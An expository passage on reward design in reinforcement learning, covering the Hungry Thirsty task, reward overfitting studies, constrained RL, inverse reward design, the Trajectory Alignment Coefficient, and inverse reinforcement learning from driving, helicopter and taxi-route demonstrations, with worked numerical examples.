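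The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, so even when the ranking of states sounds reasonable, a fairly good state that it can stay in forever may earn more than a very good one that it has to keep leaving. In a simplified example, the agent earns −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being sated. The food is six steps from the water, and thirst returns after about ten steps of eating.

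```
eat, walk to the water, walk back:  (10·1 + 6·(−1) + 6·0.8) / 22  = 0.40 per step
stay at the water:                  0.9·0.8 + 0.1·(−1)            = 0.62 per step
```

An agent that stays at the water and drinks on every step is thirsty at most a tenth of the time. The second line uses that maximum, so staying earns at least 0.62, and an agent that learns well will never eat.

The same sums show why so many rewards passed when the corners were close together but failed when they were far apart. On the 4 × 4 grid, the shortest route from food to water is three steps in the easiest placement and nine in the hardest. For eating to be the better choice, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty has to be below about 0.75 at three steps, 0.45 at six and 0.23 at nine. The true limits are probably lower, because the sums leave out the chance that the agent gets thirsty again on its way back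 to the food. The participant's 0.3 is low enough at three and six steps but too high at nine.

Nine participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. That participant's reward function still gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

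### Rewards that suit only one set-up

Knox and colleagues had warned in the driving audit that trial and error can fit a reward too closely to one set-up. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. A reward is overfitted if it beats some alternative in the designer's set-up but loses to it across a wider range of set-ups.

To see how much the set-up matters, they gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that plainly favoured staying at the water. This left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q estimates, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent sated during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update) and ranked the rewards again.

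They did the same for different algorithms, comparing Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. They used only 107 rewards, all tried by participants, because these three algorithms are slower to train. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Set-ups compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
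|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A tau of 0.07 means that, leaving ties aside, the two rankings agree on about 54% of all pairs of rewards, little better than chance. Some rewards produced very different results at different discount factors. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents were sated for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99, averaged over 1,000 training runs each.

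Chance probably explains part of the low correlations, since tau counts a swap between two nearly equal rewards as heavily as a swap between a good one and a bad one. In the first ten runs, one reward kept its agents sated for 46 steps per episode with DDQN and almost never with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were 28 and 3 steps, a much smaller but still large gap.

Under all three discount factors, the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] kept agents sated for about 50 steps per episode, at least as long as the top reward in each original ranking did. This reward is a rescaled version of the task metric, because it gives one value to every sated step and another to every hungry one. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. At the higher learning rate, however, agents trained on the rescaled metric were sated for only 27 steps, compared with 38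 for the best reward.

Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting among the participants. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by at least four sated steps per episode with any of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. One participant had tried a reward that reached 28 sated steps with DDQN but submitted another that reached 0.2.

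The 68% figure is less solid than the finding about invalid rewards. With three algorithms and several earlier rewards, an earlier reward has many chances to come out ahead. The measure also doesn't check whether the submitted reward was the best one in the participant's own set-up, so it may count some people who simply chose badly. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms, the share fell to 46%.

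Overfitting a reward can also affect other people, because practitioners reuse rewards. In the survey, 15 of the 24 practitioners had started from a reward somebody else had written. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward that defines the task and stays fixed, and another that helps a particular algorithm learn and can change when the algorithm does.

### What each extra requirement costs

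Hungry Thirsty has four numbers to set and one goal. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how well trial and error works as requirements are added. They were working on computer-controlled characters at the video game company Ubisoft. Their agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three further requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward subtracted a penalty for each step on which the agent broke a requirement, and the designer had to choose the size of each penalty.

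Roy and colleagues tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for 3 million steps on each combination. When the only requirement was to look at the marker, all seven agents met it and several also reached the goal efficiently. When they added the lava requirement, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and reached the goal efficiently. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents succeeded, after about a billion training steps in total. The search also appears in Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

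A finer grid or a second training run might have found a combination that worked. But adding a requirement multiplied the number of runs by seven while the share of successes fell. A designer working by hand would have seen only a handful of these 343 agents.

Roy and colleagues propose letting the learning algorithm set the penalties. The designer names each unwanted behaviour and states how often it may occur. The agent then learns from

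```
reward = R − λ₁·C₁ − λ₂·C₂ − λ₃·C₃
```

where R is the reward for the main task and each C is 1 on steps where the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. During training, the algorithm raises a weight λ while the behaviour is too frequent and lowers it once the frequency is within the limit. If a requirement takes the agent a long time to learn, its weight can grow until it destabilizes training, so Roy and colleagues rescale the weights to sum to 1. That can leave too little weight for the main task, and they therefore treat reaching the goal as a further requirement with its own weight. The designer still has to write R and think of every behaviour that needs a limit, but "1% of the time" is much easier to choose than a penalty of 0.25.

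### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with inverse reward design. They accept that the designer will get the reward partly wrong, and treat what the designer wrote as evidence about the reward they had in mind. The method assumes that designers test their rewards, so the written reward probably leads to good behaviour in the environments where they tested it:

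```
P(written reward | true reward)  ∝  exp(β · R_true)
```

Here R_true is the true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in those environments, and β represents how careful the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, illustrate the idea with a car whose designer tested only in clear weather and forgot to make it slow down on wet roads. In dry tests, a reward with a penalty for speeding on wet roads leads to the same driving as a reward without one, so the tests cannot rule out either. A car that plans cautiously over all the rewards that fit the tests will slow down in the rain. Similarly, a Hungry Thirsty reward tested only with food and water in adjacent corners is good evidence about that placement but weak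 evidence about the others.

Ratner and colleagues use the same reasoning to make the designer's job easier. Normally a designer tries to find one reward that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Their method then multiplies the probabilities of these rewards to find a true reward that would explain them all. In new environments, the robot plans with the average of the likely rewards.

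Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty people worked on routes through five small grids, and 60 on the movements of a robot arm near a person, a table and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. In new environments, behaviour under the resulting rewards also fell short of the best possible by 70% less. The method still did better when they also applied inverse reward design to the single reward, so the gain came partly from dividing the work.

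The advantage depends on how well the problem divides. In further tests on grids with five types of terrain, separate rewards helped most when each grid contained three or four of the types. They made little difference when each grid contained only two types, because the task was easy either way, or all five, because the problem was no longer divided. The time savings were clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the desired route and only had to reproduce it, whereas a real designer first has to decide what good behaviour is.

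Someone still has to choose the test environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that suggests them. After each revision of the reward, the system updates its probabilities for the true reward and looks for the environment where the designer's next revision should reduce its uncertainty most. The environments it suggests tend to be ones where the current reward fails.

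He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car merging into the left lane, with six weights to set. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution revised rewards over four rounds. Rewards revised using environments the system chose led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards revised using random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the system's suggestions looked easy, but in one of them the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Others exposed near misses that broke none of the rules He and Dragan had written as tests.

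All three methods have to find the best behaviour for many candidate rewards. This is feasible when a planner can compute a route quickly. He and Dragan consider the direct approach intractable when each candidate would require training an agent from scratch, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Checking a reward without training an agent

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, avoid the training cost by checking the reward directly. A person who knows the task ranks some example episodes from best to worst. The reward function ranks the same episodes by their returns, which takes only arithmetic, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau:

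```
coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))
```

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4, so the reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient doesn't change when a designer adds potential-based shaping, as long as the ranked episodes start from the same conditions.

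Muslimani and colleagues also used Hungry Thirsty in a study with 11 practitioners. Participants saw a ranking of 12 episodes, then chose between two ready-made rewards. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The test was favourable to the coefficient, though, because Muslimani and colleagues produced the ranking from the task metric itself. The coefficient therefore measured agreement with the right answer, and nobody had to spend time ranking episodes.

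In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task: choosing eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Participants saw 15 pairs of landings, and one of the researchers had marked the better landing in each pair. Everyone could see the return that their current weights gave each landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

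The groups are very small. For the five people without the coefficient, the standard error is also 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked, the group's average would have doubled.

Participants who saw the coefficient reported a lower workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand remains laborious even with good feedback. In the second half of the paper, they train a reward model directly on people's judgements about which of two episodes is better, instead of asking them for weights.

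## Learning a driving style from demonstrations

The reward designers described so far all had to put numbers on their preferences, even when they had a tool to check the result. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted to avoid this with a program that could watch a demonstration, infer a reward that would explain it, and learn to drive from that reward. Both of them could drive, but they did not believe they could confidently state the weights that a reward for driving well would need. People who teach a teenager to drive also demonstrate rather than list weights.

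### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for a given reward. IRL uses the behaviour and a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, to look for a reward that makes the behaviour optimal. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

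A reward of zero in every state solves the problem as stated, but it is useless because all policies then earn the same return, so anything the expert did was optimal. Many less trivial rewards also fit. For example, adding the same constant to the reward in every state of a never-ending task doesn't change any decision. Russell had already noticed, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

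Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The reward should make the expert's action beat the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be simple, with small values that are zero in most states. In symbols, the method looks for the reward R that solves

```
maximize    Σ [V(after expert's action) − V(after best other action)]  −  λ·Σ |R(s)|
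subject to  the expert's action is at least as good as any other in every state
            |R(s)| ≤ 1 in every state
```

Both sums run over all states, and V is the value of a state if the expert's policy is followed from there. The limit on R is needed because multiplying all the rewards by a thousand would otherwise multiply the margin by a thousand. The number λ sets the weight given to simplicity.

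In a corridor of three squares, an expert always moves right, then stays at the right-hand end. The rewards of the squares, from left to right, are x, y and z, and the discount factor is 0.9. The three margins add up to 3.8z − 1.8y − 2x. If λ is 0, the best solution pushes every reward to its limit, giving −1, −1 and 1. If λ is 3, a reward of 1 on the right-hand square still adds more to the margins than the penalty subtracts, but nonzero rewards on the other two squares do not. The solution is then 0, 0 and 1, which is the answer most people would give. If λ is 4, the penalty is larger than any possible margin, and every reward is zero again. So the method removes the useless all-zero answer only if somebody chooses λ sensibly.

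This is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) returned to it because most other approaches to IRL lead to nonconvex problems, in which a solver can find an answer that is only locally the best. But the version above needs the expert's action in every state. Two minutes of driving cover very few of the situations on a highway, so Abbeel and Ng needed a method that could work from a recording like that.

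### Describing a drive by its features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer. Each feature φ measures something about the state and lies between 0 and 1. On a highway, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1.

```
R(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + w₂·φ₂(s) + … + w_k·φ_k(s)
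```

The designer knows the features but not the weights. The reward has the same form as most hand-written driving rewards, but nobody has to set the weights by hand.

For any policy, one can add up how much of each feature it accumulates over an episode, with the usual discount. The averages of these totals are the policy's feature expectations, µ:

```
µᵢ = average of [φᵢ(s₀) + γ·φᵢ(s₁) + γ²·φᵢ(s₂) + …]
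```

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is a weighted sum of the policy's feature expectations, w₁·µ₁ + w₂·µ₂ + … + w_k·µ_k. For any fixed weights, a policy's expected return therefore depends only on its feature expectations. A program can estimate the expert's feature expectations from recordings of the expert, and the learner's by running its policy in a simulator.

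Suppose that the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's. For any weights in the allowed range,

```
|return of learner − return of expert| = |Σ wᵢ·(µᵢ(learner) − µᵢ(expert))|

≤ length(w) × distance(µ(learner), µ(expert))

≤ 1 × ε
```

The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the sum of products is never larger than the product of the two lists' lengths. The third line holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 have a length of at most 1.

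A learner that spends as much time in each lane as the expert, and collides as often, gets the same reward as the expert under any allowed weighting of those features. That includes the expert's own weights, so the algorithm doesn't need to recover them.

### Finding a policy that matches

The remaining task is to find such a policy. The algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and training on it:

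1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, t.
3. If t is no more than ε, stop.
4. Train an agent to find the best policy under the reward with these weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

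Step 2, the inverse step, uses Ng and Russell's margin again. Its calculation is the same one that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to separate two groups of points. The essay *Apprenticeship Learning and Mimicry* therefore treats the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts so far. Training then looks for a policy that the classifier would classify as the expert's.

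When the algorithm stops, no allowed weights favour the expert over all the learned policies by more than ε. So under the expert's true weights, at least one of those policies is nearly as good as the expert. The algorithm cannot identify which one because the true weights are unknown. The designer can choose a policy after inspecting at most k + 1 of them. Alternatively, a further calculation finds a mixture of the policies whose feature expectations are as close as possible to the expert's. To use the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

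An invented example with two features, being in the right lane and tailgating, illustrates the procedure. For readability, feature expectations are given as shares of driving time. The driver spends 80% of the time in the right lane and 20% tailgating, or (0.8, 0.2). The driver's true weights, which the algorithm is not given, are 0.5 for the right lane and −0.5 for tailgating. The first policy drives haphazardly and has feature expectations of (0.4, 0.5).

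| Round | Weight on right lane | Weight on tailgating | Margin | Best policy under these weights | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.50 | Always stay in the right lane | (1.0, 0.4) |
| 2 | −0.16 | −0.99 | 0.23 | Use the right lane only when it is clear | (0.6, 0.0) |
| 3 | | | 0 | Stop | |

In round 1, the weights point from the haphazard policy towards the driver, and they reward the right lane so much that the agent never leaves it, even behind slow cars. In round 2, the driver differs from the agent most clearly in tailgating less. The new weights penalize tailgating severely and the right lane slightly, even though the driver prefers that lane. In round 3, the driver's point lies exactly halfway between the last two policies, so no weights can separate it from both. Using each policy for half of the trips gives (0.8, 0.2), and under the true weights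 this mixture earns 0.5·0.8 − 0.5·0.2 = 0.3, the same as the driver.

The algorithm has matched the driver's average features without identifying the true weights. The weights in round 1 were nearly in the right proportion, but the algorithm had no way to detect that, and in round 2 the weight on the right lane has the wrong sign. The mixture also behaves differently from the driver on individual trips. The driver tailgates for a fifth of every trip, while the mixture tailgates for 40% of one trip and not at all on the next, which gives the same average. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as a weakness of feature matching, since several policies can have the same feature expectations. Later probabilistic methods add a rule for choosing among them.

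Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also calculated how many recorded episodes are enough for the guarantee to hold with high probability. With 15 features, a 95% chance of success and a permitted shortfall of 10% of the largest possible return, their formula gives a worst-case figure of about 19,000 episodes. Their highway experiment used one episode.

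### Five styles on a simulated highway

In the experiment, a car travelled along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. It could steer into any lane or drive beside the road on either side. Because it could not brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's lane or roadside position. The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, with a distance of zero counting as a collision.

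One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, or 1,200 time steps. Some styles were deliberately terrible, to test whether the algorithm would learn the demonstrated style or just drive sensibly. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

| Style | Time in collision (driver / learned) | Main position | Time there (driver / learned) | Learned weight on collisions |
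|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | Right lane | 60% / 60% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | Right lane | 47% / 58% | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | Right lane | 71% / 74% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | Off the road, right | 71% / 73% | 0.108 |
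| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | Middle lane | 100% / 100% | 0.009 |

The policies reproduced the styles closely, though the nasty one spent slightly more time hitting cars than its demonstrator had. The learned weights also look sensible. The weight on collisions was negative for the nice styles, positive for the nasty ones and close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng had never written a true reward, so they could not use one to score the policies. Instead, they judged the match by watching the drives and comparing the features.

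These weights are a poor measure of what the driver cared about. In the nice style, the reward is 0.024 higher per step in the right lane than in the middle lane, and a collision lowers it by 0.077 per step. A tenth of a second in collision therefore lowers the reward about as much as a third of a second in the middle lane instead of the right, leaving aside the weights on other distances, which the published results omit. The trade-off looks as bad as any in the audit of driving rewards, but it does little harm in this simulator because the car can nearly always dodge. Two minutes of driving without a crash show that the driver avoids collisions, but give little indication of how much the driver would give up to avoid one.

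### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use a demonstration. It treats the demonstration as a list of examples, each pairing a recorded state with the action the expert took. A program learns to predict the action from the state, as it might learn to predict a label from a photograph. The method uses no reward and doesn't need a model of the environment.

The weakness of copying the expert's actions is that the recordings only cover states that the expert reached. A small error puts the copied driver in a slightly unfamiliar state, where its next prediction is less reliable, and *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes how such errors compound. Suppose that the copied driver makes ten decisions per second, each with a 1% chance of taking it into a situation that the expert never demonstrated. The chance that it avoids such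 situations for ten seconds is only 37%. A good human driver rarely drifts towards the ditch, so the recordings contain few examples of steering away from it. A reward built from features is defined in every state, including those near the ditch, so an agent that trains on it can practise recovering.

Abbeel and Ng compared inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with copying the expert on grids of 128 × 128 squares, where 30% of moves went in a random direction. Each grid was divided into 64 blocks, each with its own feature, and a few blocks had a hidden positive reward. The copying method repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. IRL came close to the expert's return after a few demonstrations, while copying needed far more. Two other methods, which learned a single rule for each block, never matched IRL because the expert's route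 through a block was too varied for one rule to describe.

IRL had an advantage in this comparison because the algorithm had an exact model of the grid and an exact method for finding the best policy, whereas the copying method used only the demonstrations. The copying method also had a crude fallback, which was to move at random in unfamiliar squares. The result shows that IRL can save the expert's time when a good model is available, but it is weaker evidence for cases where someone has to build the model first.

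A second advertised advantage of IRL is that an inferred reward should still be useful when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change, such as noisier movement, will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward remains valid and the agent can retrain on it. This is a good argument if the reward is right, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the policy, not the weights. Suppose the designer in the two-feature example reuses the weights from round 2 on an empty road. Tailgating is impossible there, so only the small penalty on the right lane affects the car's choices, and it avoids the right lane, where the driver would always stay.

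### Teaching a helicopter aerobatics

The best-known successes of learning from demonstrations came from a real radio-controlled helicopter. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly the helicopter and used the flights to help find both a model of how it moves and a reward function. They then used the model and the reward function for reinforcement learning. The helicopter completed a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, none of which an autonomous helicopter had flown before.

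Such manoeuvres are difficult to learn partly because the pilot never flies one perfectly. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) treated several flawed flights as attempts at the same intended path and wrote an algorithm to infer that path. The flaws differ from flight to flight, so the features the attempts share reveal more about the pilot's intention than any single attempt does. The helicopter then learned to follow the inferred path, and they report that it outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. It also flew the first autonomous loops and a complete airshow, including the transitions between manoeuvres.

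In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) taught a helicopter to fly "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, from demonstrations of in-place flips. The pilot did not have to demonstrate chaos itself.

These results are stronger than those of the highway experiment, because the helicopter flew in real air with real sensors and could crash. But they also rest on an easier kind of reward. In aerobatics, the task is to follow a particular path, so the reward can measure how far the helicopter is from that path. Abbeel and Ng had explained in 2004 that this would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different every time and a car that retraced the expert's path would hit other cars.

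### What people still have to supply

In the highway experiment, IRL learned the weights of the reward, but Abbeel and Ng still chose the features. If a driver slows down near cyclists and no feature records cyclists, the algorithm may miss the habit or attribute it to something else that happened to be nearby. Abbeel and Ng showed that the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the largest error that the missing features cause in any state, so small errors are tolerable, but leaving out pedestrians causes a large one.

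A designer could avoid choosing features by including a very large number of them, even one for every combination of state and action, but the expert would then have to give more demonstrations. On the 128 × 128 grid, using one feature per square instead of one per block would raise the number of demonstrations given by Abbeel and Ng's formula more than 250-fold. Abbeel and Ng left the automatic construction of features to future work. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later took up the problem and compared its method with theirs on a simulated highway, using a lawful driver and an "outlaw" as the experts. Others have replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network.

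The method also requires repeated training in a model or simulator. Each of the 30 rounds on the highway meant solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem, which took little computation only because the researchers had reduced the highway to a small number of discrete states. Building the model was a large part of the helicopter work. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* describes building one from flights under human control and then improving it with data from autonomous flights.

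Finally, learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. Many people can drive, but few can fly a helicopter upside down, and nobody can demonstrate how to move a robot with a body unlike any animal's. Abbeel and Ng do not require the expert to be optimal, but they guarantee only performance close to the expert's, so a mediocre driver may produce a mediocre policy. Ng and Russell had already listed imperfect experts as a problem for further research. Researchers were still studying it in 2026, when *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* combined several imperfect demonstrators, each of whom can narrow the set of possible rewards.

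## Learning route preferences from taxi drivers

Two taxi drivers may take different routes between the same two corners, and one driver may change routes from day to day, so no sensible reward makes every recorded trip the best one. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) handled this by treating each trip as a random choice in which better routes are more likely. They used this model to infer the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and later researchers extended it to robot arms and Google Maps.

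### Thirteen thousand trips across Pittsburgh

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks while GPS receivers logged their positions. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the GPS traces to a road map and split them at long stops into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

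The map has more than 300,000 states, which are road segments, and 900,000 actions, which are moves from one segment to the next at an intersection. Each segment carries a negative reward until the driver reaches the destination. Trips have different destinations, but the reward uses the same weights for all of them, so every trip helps to estimate those weights.

As in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, the reward is a weighted sum of features that people chose. Most of the 22 features count the miles a route covers on roads of a given type, speed or number of lanes. The others count how often the driver goes straight, turns left or right, or makes a hard left or right.

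### Better routes are more likely

Abbeel and Ng looked for behaviour whose average features match the expert's, but many different mixtures of routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which means taking the most even distribution that still matches the averages. Such a distribution contains no preference that the data do not require. It has a simple form:

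```
P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z

Z = sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes
```

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that three routes lead to the station, with rewards of −10, −11 and −14. Compared with the first route, the second has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.368 and the third a weight of exp(−4) = 0.018. Dividing by the total of 1.386 gives

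```
P(−10) = 0.72        P(−11) = 0.27        P(−14) = 0.01
```

Only the differences between the rewards matter, and each extra unit of reward makes a route 2.7 times as likely. The size of the weights therefore measures how consistent the drivers are. If all three rewards were twice as large, the best route would have a probability of 0.88.

A driver who takes the third route has done something unlikely but possible, so the program can treat the trip as a lapse and does not have to find a reward that makes that route the best. Maximum margin planning, an IRL method from 2006, by contrast looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route clearly beats every alternative. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the method has serious drawbacks when no such reward exists.

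### Adjusting the weights

To learn the weights w, the program looks for the values that make the recorded trips as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of the formula for one trip gives

```
log P(trip) = w₁·f₁(trip) + w₂·f₂(trip) + …  −  log Z
```

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature counts. Increasing wᵢ slightly changes the first part at a rate of fᵢ(trip). It changes log Z at the rate

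```
Σ fᵢ(route)·exp(reward of route) / Z  =  Σ P(route)·fᵢ(route)
```

with both sums running over all routes. This is the average of feature i that the current weights predict. Averaged over the recorded trips, the gradient, which is the direction in which to change each weight, is therefore

```
gradient for wᵢ  =  observed average of feature i − expected average of feature i
```

In an invented example, a program scores three routes by distance and number of left turns, starting with weights of −2 per mile and −1 per left turn. Of 100 recorded trips, 60 follow route A, 39 follow B and one follows C.

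| Route | Miles | Left turns | Reward | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −10 | 72% | 60% |
| B | 5 | 1 | −11 | 27% | 39% |
| C | 5 | 4 | −14 | 1% | 1% |

The recorded trips average 4.40 miles and 1.63 left turns, while the weights predict 4.28 miles and 1.76 left turns. The gradient is therefore +0.12 for miles and −0.13 for left turns, so the program penalizes miles slightly less and left turns slightly more. After many such steps, the weights settle at about −1.65 for miles and −1.22 for left turns, where each route's predicted share of trips equals its observed share. Without the single trip along C, the program could always improve the fit by making both weights more negative, so they would decrease without limit.

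On a fixed road map, this procedure cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally optimal. When it finishes, the gradient is zero, so the expected features equal the observed ones, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the return applies.

Listing every route across a city is impossible, so the program computes the expected features in two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each segment, the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. Comparing these sums at an intersection gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate how often a driver would be expected to use each segment. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only reasonably good routes.

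### How well the predictions matched

Ziebart and colleagues gave each method the start and end of each test trip and compared the predicted routes with the real ones. The simplest baseline picked the fastest route based on the speed of each road. The other baselines were maximum margin planning and an action-based model, in which the driver chooses at each intersection according to the best route available after each turn.

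| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy method was best on both measures, by statistically significant margins. But most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning weights at all, since the version of the action-based model that chose the best route under its learned weights came within about two percentage points. The fastest-route baseline was also crude, because it had no information about traffic.

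The two probabilistic models differ more in the probabilities they assign. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model splits the drivers evenly at the first intersection, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The shares may differ on the return trip. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions. Based on the average log probability, the maximum-entropy model made a typical recorded trip about 2.9 times as likely as the action-based model did. The paper's text and table disagree on whether these were training or test trips.

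### Neural rewards for a robot arm

Ziebart and colleagues needed a list of features and a map on which a program could add up all the routes. A robot arm has no such map. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) removed both requirements while keeping the formula for the probabilities. A neural network computes the reward from the state of the robot, and the robot's own attempts provide an estimate of Z:

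```
Z ≈ average over attempts of  exp(reward of attempt) / q(attempt)
```

Here q is the probability that the robot's policy produces that attempt, and dividing by it corrects for the policy favouring some attempts over others. The estimate is poor if the robot never tries anything good, because the best attempts contribute most to Z. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm therefore adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable, then improves the policy a little under the new reward. This also removes the need to train an agent from scratch for each candidate reward, as Abbeel and Ng did.

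A network with thousands of parameters can fit 30 demonstrations in many useless ways, so Finn and colleagues added two constraints. The reward should change at a steady rate during an attempt, and it should keep rising during a demonstration. The second constraint assumes that the task is to reach some final state, which is true of putting a plate in a rack but not of driving in traffic.

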